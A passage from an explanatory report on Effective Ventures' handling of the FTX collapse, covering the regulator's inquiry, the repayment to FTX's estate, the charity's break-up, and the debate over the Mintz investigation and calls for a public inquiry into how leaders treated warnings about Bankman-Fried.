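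The inquiry covered less than some of EV's critics wanted. The Commission regulates only EV UK, while most of the FTX money that EV repaid came from EV US. The report also contains nothing about the warnings of 2018 and 2019 or MacAskill's endorsements of Bankman-Fried. It is good evidence that the British trustees looked after the money once FTX had failed, but it cannot show whether EV's leaders should have been more careful about taking it.

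### The settlement with FTX's estate

Robinson announced on 13 December 2023 that both charities had settled with FTX's bankruptcy estate. Together they paid $26,786,503, equal to the total they had received from FTX and the FTX Foundation in 2022. The Charity Commission puts EV UK's share at $4,246,503, so EV US must have paid $22,540,000, or about 84% of the total.

The settlement total is lower than press reports of FTX's giving might suggest. TIME's figures for CEA and Longview Philanthropy alone add up to $31.8 million. Part of the difference may be grants that FTX announced but never paid. The settlement total also counts only money received in 2022, so it leaves out Bankman-Fried's earlier donations, such as those to 80,000 Hours before 2017.

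EV had spent some of the FTX money before the collapse. Robinson wrote that every dollar in the settlement came either from FTX originally or from other donors who knew about and supported this use of their gifts. He did not name those donors. The arrangement mattered to EV's projects because it let them tell future donors that none of their money would go to the estate.

EV UK took independent legal advice, decided to settle, and only then told the Commission. The Commission took no part in the negotiations and did not say whether full repayment was necessary. The estate accepted no discount, at least on the 2022 money. Robinson expected the agreement to end matters between EV and the estate permanently.

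### New rules for donors, money and conflicts

The charities had spent much of 2023 changing how they worked. Robinson writes that the boards had begun discussing reforms before FTX failed but had mostly not carried them out. He also says that none of the changes the Commission praised came from its recommendations to EV.

EV hired full-time lawyers and more experienced finance staff. It required projects to keep money in reserve, set conditions for when projects could spend it, and wrote rules to stop a project from running out of money in a disorderly way. EV US changed its auditor. In 2024 the auditors were still asking for improvements, including more and better reconciliations, which are routine checks that an organisation's books match its bank records.

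EV also gave more attention to conflicts of interest. Its lawyers keep a register, every board meeting opens with a request for disclosures, and new trustees sign a declaration and receive training. These rules address fairly directly the gaps that the Commission identified. Robinson acknowledged one conflict that could be managed but not removed. From early 2024 he was chief executive of both EV US and CEA, a project that EV US was supposed to oversee. EV had looked for someone to replace him at EV US but found no one with enough operational experience and knowledge of its unusual difficulties. He said he would withdraw from decisions where the two organisations' interests diverged, such as those about CEA's departure.

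Before the collapse, EV had a policy on checking donors, but Robinson could not tell how much effort went into applying it. EV now checks the background of everyone who gives, or seems likely to give, more than $50,000. It also keeps a list of people whose money it will not take, and at least one project decided not to approach a donor because of the new process.

Robinson doubts that any of this would have exposed FTX. The commercial database EV uses relies mainly on existing legal cases and published reports of misconduct, and Bankman-Fried had no such record when EV took the money. He thinks finding the fraud would have required at least a financial audit by experts. Even that might have failed, since FTX had passed an audit before it collapsed.

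EV also says it is now more willing to turn down money because of doubts about a donor's character, even without evidence of a crime. This part of the reform seems more relevant to Bankman-Fried, since the complaints that came out of Alameda in 2018 were largely about his character. A charity that took them seriously would not have discovered the missing deposits, but it might have accepted less of his money or kept its trustees out of his foundation. How much this helps depends on whether the people who hear such complaints pass them on to EV, and Robinson concedes that EV may not receive all the relevant information.

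EV also remained dependent on one main funder after FTX collapsed. Open Philanthropy provided most of EV UK's funding, and EV still listed the possible loss of that funding among its main risks in its accounts for the year to June 2025.

### The decision to break up EV

In November 2023 EV UK's trustees decided to turn all its projects into independent organisations. Robinson announced the plan for both charities alongside the settlement. He expected the separations to take one to two years and said EV would probably not act as a fiscal sponsor for multiple projects afterwards.

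Robinson's main argument was about shared legal risk, which had also made EV's communications policy so cautious. Separate charities can each decide how much risk to accept, and their boards can give one organisation their full attention. He still thought that fiscal sponsorship could work if someone did it properly, and EV had made it much easier for young projects to start. Breaking up EV meant losing that convenience and the savings from shared administration.

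The projects left Effective Ventures one at a time. Giving What We Can set up its own charities in Britain and America. 80,000 Hours created two British entities with separate boards, a nonprofit company that runs its services and a registered charity that handles donations (80,000 Hours, 2025). Other projects that left included Forethought, a research group, and Non-Trivial, which runs an online fellowship for teenagers.

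| Project | Date it left EV |
|---|---|
| Giving What We Can | 31 August 2024 |
| Centre for the Governance of AI | 15 November 2024 |
| Forethought | 28 February 2025 |
| 80,000 Hours | 31 March 2025 |
| Non-Trivial | 11 April 2025 |

EV also closed Wytham Abbey, which it had bought in 2022. It first offered the building at the price it had paid, then cut the price sharply on valuers' advice and recorded a loss of £8.6 million in its accounts. It completed the sale in November 2025 for £6 million.

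### CEA and EV in 2026

CEA was slower to leave EV, although it had announced early in the process that it would go. It said in *CEA is spinning out of Effective Ventures* that having its own legal entities and operations staff would suit its goals better. Early in 2025 it decided to absorb EA Funds, partly because running a grant-making charity in several countries is "devilishly difficult", according to *EA Funds and CEA are merging*. The two had planned to merge and leave EV at the same time, but the departure was delayed, so they merged inside EV on 1 July 2025.

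Early in 2026, CEA was the last project left in EV. "We are still a project of Effective Ventures," Robinson wrote in CEA's *Building sustainable momentum* (2026), which gave early to mid-2026 as the new target for leaving. A reader asked why CEA still wanted to leave, since it now had EV to itself. CEA replied that it wanted a structure designed for a single organisation. For example, it said, the new structure would need only one chief executive, while EV's needs one in each country.

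The reader had a point, because the break-up was meant to stop one project's legal troubles from spreading to the others, and the departure of all the other projects had largely achieved that. CEA had also taken over much of its own administration. Its operations team grew from 5 people to 16 during 2025 and included finance, legal and recruitment staff, some of whom had transferred from EV.

Neither organisation appears to have announced since then that CEA has left. An undated notice on CEA's website calls it "an Effective Ventures project", but the notice may be out of date. EV UK's entry on the official register, the Charity Commission's *Charity overview Effective Ventures Foundation*, includes accounts to June 2025 and still lists Giving What We Can and 80,000 Hours as current projects, although both had left by then. A news agency article from November 2026, eNCA's *Under fire over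 AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026), identifies Robinson as the head of CEA but doesn't mention CEA's legal status. The evidence suggests that CEA was still legally part of EV in early 2026, though it may have become independent since.

EV UK's income fell from £31.7 million in the year to June 2024 to £12.1 million the year after, and its funds fell from £43.3 million to £17.8 million. Effective Ventures still presents it as a registered charity with a board. Its trustees do not intend to take on new projects, and when they signed the latest accounts in January 2026, they expected to wind the charity down "in 2026 or beyond".

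## The Mintz investigation and the argument over a public one

### What Mintz did and what EV published

Shortly after FTX collapsed, EV hired the law firm Mintz to examine its relationship with FTX and Alameda. Jason Halperin led the investigation. He had been a federal prosecutor for 11 years in the Southern District of New York, the office that later prosecuted Bankman-Fried. His team interviewed dozens of witnesses and reviewed tens of thousands of messages and documents. Mintz finished in September 2023, and Robinson announced the result on 13 December, in the same post as the settlement with FTX's estate.

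The published result was a single sentence stating that Mintz had found no evidence that anyone at EV, including employees, project leaders and trustees, was aware of Bankman-Fried's criminal fraud. Halperin confirmed this on the Forum the next day and cited testimony from the trial, which took place after his team had finished. Three of Bankman-Fried's colleagues, Caroline Ellison, Gary Wang and Nishad Singh, had pleaded guilty and testified for the prosecution that only they and Bankman-Fried had known of the fraud.

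EV released nothing more and said it did not plan to. Robinson explained that witnesses had not agreed to make public what they had said in confidence, and that EV could lose its legal privilege if it published more. The investigation and related work cost more than $750,000 in legal fees, not counting EV staff time.

The finding is fairly solid on the question it addresses, since the trial testimony came from people with no obvious reason to protect EV. But EV's critics mostly wanted to know what its leaders had done with the warnings about Bankman-Fried's character, and the leaders could have misjudged those warnings badly without knowing of any crime. One Forum commenter called the finding "an exceedingly low bar to meet" and guessed that if Mintz had cleared EV of negligence, EV would have said so. The guess is weaker than the criticism, because EV's reasons for secrecy could apply to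 good news too, and Mintz may never have assessed negligence.

### How far the investigation went

Kagan (2024), in *Quick Update on Leaving the Board of EV*, described the investigation as narrow and mainly about EV's legal exposure. Robinson gave a broader account six months later. He wrote that different people at EV had wanted it for different reasons, and he listed three:

- EV needed the facts in case FTX's estate sued.
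- EV UK wanted to show the Charity Commission that it was looking for its own faults.
- EV's leaders wanted to know whether anyone had taken part in wrongdoing at FTX, or had done anything else that should affect whether they held influential positions.

The first two reasons fit Kagan's description well. The third covers the kind of judgement critics cared about, but EV has not said what Mintz concluded about it, beyond the sentence about knowledge of the fraud. Kagan and Robinson may both be right if the investigation touched on people's conduct but focused mostly on legal risk.

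In *Why hasn't EA done an SBF investigation and postmortem?* (2024), Rob Bensinger, a Forum writer who campaigned for a wider inquiry, first described the investigation as purely about legal risk. After talking to someone involved in the movement's early response to FTX, he wrote that it had probably been somewhat broader and might have covered subjects such as conflict-of-interest policies. He also reported Habryka's view, based on documents and conversations, that most people at CEA had not found the investigation helpful for internal reform.

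### The case for a public inquiry

Kagan had meant to explain her resignation in 2023 but decided against it, partly because speaking was very hard on her and partly because she thought it would make no difference. In April 2024, she wrote that she had left over significant disagreements with EV's board and the movement's leaders about their actions before and after the collapse. In her view, some leaders ignored warning signs about Bankman-Fried, promoted him as a good person, tied the movement to FTX and, after the fraud came out, "were uninterested in reforms or investigations".

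She supported the repayment and the break-up of EV, but worried that the movement would not learn the right lessons. She asked for an external inquiry with public results, and for clarity about who, if anyone, leads the movement and what they are responsible for.

Kagan's charge carries weight because she sat on EV US's board during the first months of the crisis, but it is hard to check because she named nobody and described no particular decision. In the replies to her post, David Mathers complained that this vagueness might protect people who had behaved badly, might make forgivable mistakes sound worse than they were, and was unfair to any leader who had done nothing wrong. Jason suggested that organisations could make it easier for former trustees to speak by releasing them from their legal duties and promising not to sue for libel.

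A CEA employee answered Kagan's worry about lessons with survey data. At the Meta Coordination Forum, a gathering for people who help run the movement, 39 attendees had rated how much FTX had changed what they did at work. The average was 4.2 on a scale from 1 (no change) to 7 (a very significant change). Habryka objected that the figure could not show that people had changed for the better, because even leaders planning a fraud of their own would have changed their behaviour after FTX, if only to avoid getting caught.

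Bensinger saw a postmortem as an obvious step after a disaster. He mainly wanted to know what had happened to the warnings about Bankman-Fried. A number of people had considered Bankman-Fried untrustworthy while 80,000 Hours and MacAskill were holding him up as an example, and nobody had explained how both views had lasted so long. Bensinger did not blame the movement for missing a fraud that investors had also missed.

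Since few people were publicly arguing against an inquiry, Bensinger wrote a dialogue with an imaginary opponent. The opponent says that well-connected people have already asked around and found nothing worse than confusion and too much trust. The opponent also argues that FTX gets attention because it is famous, and that people would learn no more from it than from other mistakes. Finally, the opponent says that most of the leaders close to Bankman-Fried were his victims, and that an inquiry would punish them again. Bensinger replies that friends swapping stories at dinner parties are bad at checking facts, and that high-stakes cases can reveal faults that are hard to see in ordinary ones.

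Michael_PJ opposed a public investigation. He was satisfied with the broad picture that probably nobody knew of the fraud and that various people had misjudged Bankman-Fried, and he thought those people should reflect on their own mistakes. He also objected to demands that "EA" investigate itself, because they didn't address which organisation would do the work, whom it would investigate and how else the money could be spent.

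Bensinger heard other explanations in private. His contact from the early response said leaders had been short of time and law firms were badly suited to this kind of inquiry. The contact added that old confidentiality agreements were an obstacle, that a court might demand whatever witnesses said, and that many leaders thought they already knew what had happened and found it rather boring. The contact did not think leaders were protecting anyone's reputation, but Habryka thought they held any inquiry to an impossibly high standard because they feared the publicity from a bad one.

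In mid-April 2024, a CEA employee told Bensinger that the Charity Commission's inquiry was another obstacle, because the regulator might misread an unusually self-critical remark. Jason accepted that this could make EV UK cautious, but saw no reason for it to stop work elsewhere. The Commission published its report five weeks later, which removed this reason for caution.

### Gaps in the leaders' accounts

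In July 2024, a writer using the name AnonymousEAForumAccount compared the leaders' statements with the public record. The writer thought it "incredibly unlikely" that any of them had known of the fraud or should have anticipated it, but complained that they still had not been open about Bankman-Fried's past as a CEA employee, board member and donor. The writer had seen MacAskill mention the board seat only in a footnote, and 80,000 Hours' page about its FTX mistakes left out Bankman-Fried's early donations.

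The writer also pointed to conflicts with press reports. TIME reported that people had told MacAskill of inappropriate relationships between Bankman-Fried and subordinates. Bankman-Fried declined to answer TIME's questions. MacAskill told Greenberg in their podcast interview that he had heard of one relationship with someone at Alameda, in 2022, and had not heard anything bad about it. Twenty months after the bankruptcy, the writer was still asking who had seen the Slack warning of July 2022 and whether CEA had carried out the reviews that Semafor and TIME reported.

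In the *Washington Post* in March 2024, Robinson presented new leadership on the board and staff as part of EV's reforms. The writer found this misleading, since Kagan had left because she thought reform was lacking. Habryka said he knew of nobody CEA had dismissed over FTX. The writer also suggested that MacAskill might have misled listeners by describing the Mintz investigation as one into relationships between the charity and FTX. This seems unfair, because Halperin described his assignment in almost the same words.

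The writer also noticed that the FTX section of CEA's web page *Mistakes we’ve made* listed no mistakes, which was still true in September 2026. The section says that FTX's collapse did enormous harm to customers and made CEA reflect on the principles it promotes, and it repeats the Mintz finding.

Elsewhere the page is thorough, even about small things. CEA admits that nobody checked a conference inbox for 36 days and that a pledge form was broken for two weeks. It also says that the board gave its leaders too little oversight between 2016 and 2019, but doesn't mention that Bankman-Fried was on the board during that period. On a separate matter, CEA writes that its staff's first steps to address concerns about a trustee's behaviour "weren't adequate" and that EV hired an outside law firm to investigate.

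CEA last updated the page in January 2024 and now marks it as no longer actively maintained, so the FTX section may not reflect what CEA's leaders think today. In October 2024, Robinson wrote that EV had made mistakes that hurt the community, and described several of them. CEA has not added any of this to the page.

### Robinson's case against an inquiry

Robinson set out his objections in the same October post. He thought people wanted an inquiry to restore trust, which meant finding out who knew what and when, and to improve how the movement works, which might call for something like the aviation industry's blameless accident reviews. He doubted that an inquiry would do either.

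His first premise was that reporters and courts had already covered FTX so fully that new facts would have to come from private individuals, who had legal and reputational reasons to keep quiet. The legal risk was real. Jason noted that Alameda's bankruptcy estate had sued Beckstead and that the case was not dismissed until March 2024. But CEA and EV should be able to answer some of the open questions from their own records: when Bankman-Fried sat on the board, how much he gave, and whether CEA reviewed its ties to Alameda.

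Jason proposed an unconditional offer to pay the legal fees of the people who did face a risk. Plaintiffs with weak cases often count on the cost of a defence to force a settlement, so he expected the offer to prevent many lawsuits.

Robinson also argued that the two purposes of an inquiry would conflict, because witnesses would talk only if the investigator promised to keep the findings vague and anonymous, while readers would trust only a detailed report. Bensinger thought a professional could publish the main events and many of the details while leaving out some names.

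The Forum commenter who had called the Mintz finding a low bar suggested that EV could have published a list of questions before the work began and committed the investigator to answer each on a scale from almost certain to ruled out. The questions might have included whether anyone at EV had raised concerns about fraud, whether anyone had tried to silence a critic, and whether anyone had been negligent in vetting Bankman-Fried as a donor. Readers would have learned the conclusions without seeing the testimony, and they would have noticed if EV withheld an answer. This seems to me the best reply to Robinson's point, though it came too late for the Mintz investigation.

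Choosing an investigator was also difficult. Robinson thought sceptics would not believe anyone from EV, CEA or another established EA organisation, while an outsider would struggle to understand the movement well enough to convince its members. Owen Cotton-Barratt, a former EV UK trustee, had similar doubts but still supported more investigation, and he did not fully understand why EV had shared so little of the last one. He did not want lawyers to judge the matter, because they might mostly ask whether people had kept legal risk low. He preferred that several sensible people, some from outside the movement, do some fact-finding together and then each write their own assessment, so that no single author would need to satisfy everybody.

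Finally, Robinson thought there were better uses for the money and staff time, and gave the cost of the Mintz investigation as a guide. He put the combined budget of EV's projects at over $100 million, so the fees he cited were less than 1% of it. Cotton-Barratt also expected a serious inquiry to cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, and was unsure whether donors would pay for it. He suggested raising the money specifically for the inquiry, so that it would at least not come from charities whose donors had other aims.

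Robinson added that anyone with information was free to share it without an inquiry, since EV was no longer blocking them. This fits poorly with his first premise, that the people who know most have little reason to talk. His objections are convincing against an inquiry that promises a complete and definitive account, but less so against one that answers a short list of factual questions.

### Whether better use of rumours would have helped

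Ben West, an early Alameda employee who ran CEA as interim managing director in 2023, thought rumours were a poor way to detect fraud, whatever an inquiry might find. He argued that a bank that relied on its executives hearing gossip about misconduct would have bad risk management, and that after a fraud nobody would advise it to listen to gossip more carefully. Even if some rumour about Bankman-Fried had been accurate, West would not want the movement to rely on rumours next time. He preferred to look at formal controls, such as asking companies founded to earn money for charity to adopt parts of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, an American law on corporate accounting.

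Mathers objected to the word "rumour". According to press reports, people who had worked with Bankman-Fried had described serious dishonesty they had seen themselves, which is much better evidence than gossip. Mathers also wanted to know whether any leader had suspected Bankman-Fried and backed him anyway because the potential benefits were so large. An inquiry could help people judge leaders even if it did nothing to prevent fraud.

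Habryka agreed with West that rumours are a poor defence, but thought this was a reason to investigate. He believed leaders still relied mainly on rumours and would not look for anything better until someone showed how rumours had failed. West replied that anyone who wants a better system should work on one directly. He thought the real obstacles were that few people in the movement understand fraud prevention, and that standard methods assume a risk manager with formal authority, which nobody has over the movement as a whole.

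Jason thought their level of generality was unhelpful, and that an inquiry could offer either narrower lessons about frauds that resemble FTX or broader ones about how the movement deals with untrustworthy people. He also doubted that a fraud like FTX was so hard to detect. He thought a competent forensic accountant with access to the books would have seen the mixed bank accounts within days, so charities could ask for outside assurances before accepting very large gifts.

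Jason also responded to the common point that major investors had missed the fraud too. He argued that an investor loses no more from a fraud than from an ordinary business failure, while a charity that has taken stolen money also faces legal claims and damage to its reputation.

West's case rests partly on *Why They Do It*, a book on white-collar crime by Eugene Soltes. West concludes from it that character is a poor guide to who will commit such crimes. MacAskill drew on the same book in his interview with Greenberg to argue for more attention to governance. Several people disputed this reading in the comments on Greenberg's post about the interview, *What should the EA community learn from the FTX / SBF disaster?* (spencerg, 2024). Ryan Carey pointed out that Bankman-Fried's co-defendants said they had known they were doing wrong, which does not fit the idea that fraudsters fail to see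 their actions as fraud. Another commenter quoted passages in which Soltes describes the fraudster Bernard Madoff as strikingly callous. David Althaus called the choice between character and governance a false one, because an organisation needs both good rules and people who can judge character.

West's argument is a good reason not to expect an inquiry to prevent the next fraud. It is less of an answer to Kagan, who was asking about the leaders' judgement and their interest in reform. West was weakly in favour of someone better known than him writing up the rumours that person had heard, mainly because he expected readers to find the rumours unremarkable.

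### What has followed

Volunteers have tried to fill the gap. In April 2024, a Forum user called AnotherAnonymousFTXAccount published a first attempt at a review that traced Bankman-Fried's ties to the movement chronologically. At each stage the author asked how the movement might have contributed to the crime and what it should do differently. The author thought the founding of the FTX Foundation and the Future Fund raised the biggest questions.

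In August 2024 Evan Gaensbauer, who had taken part in the movement for over a decade, announced under Kagan's post that he would start his own inquiry. He said he was in contact with people who had private information dating back to 2018, and that he hoped to find funding from critics and former members. Two months later, Robinson wrote that EV had no plans for further investigation.

It is unclear whether anyone has since completed the kind of inquiry Kagan asked for. In autumn 2026, when the movement's links to AI companies brought it renewed attention, Robinson told the news agency AFP that he saw a chance to open up, because "people are curious to learn about us now". His quoted remarks are about explaining the movement's ideas better. The article, carried by eNCA, says FTX's collapse badly damaged the movement but does not mention the Mintz investigation or a public inquiry.
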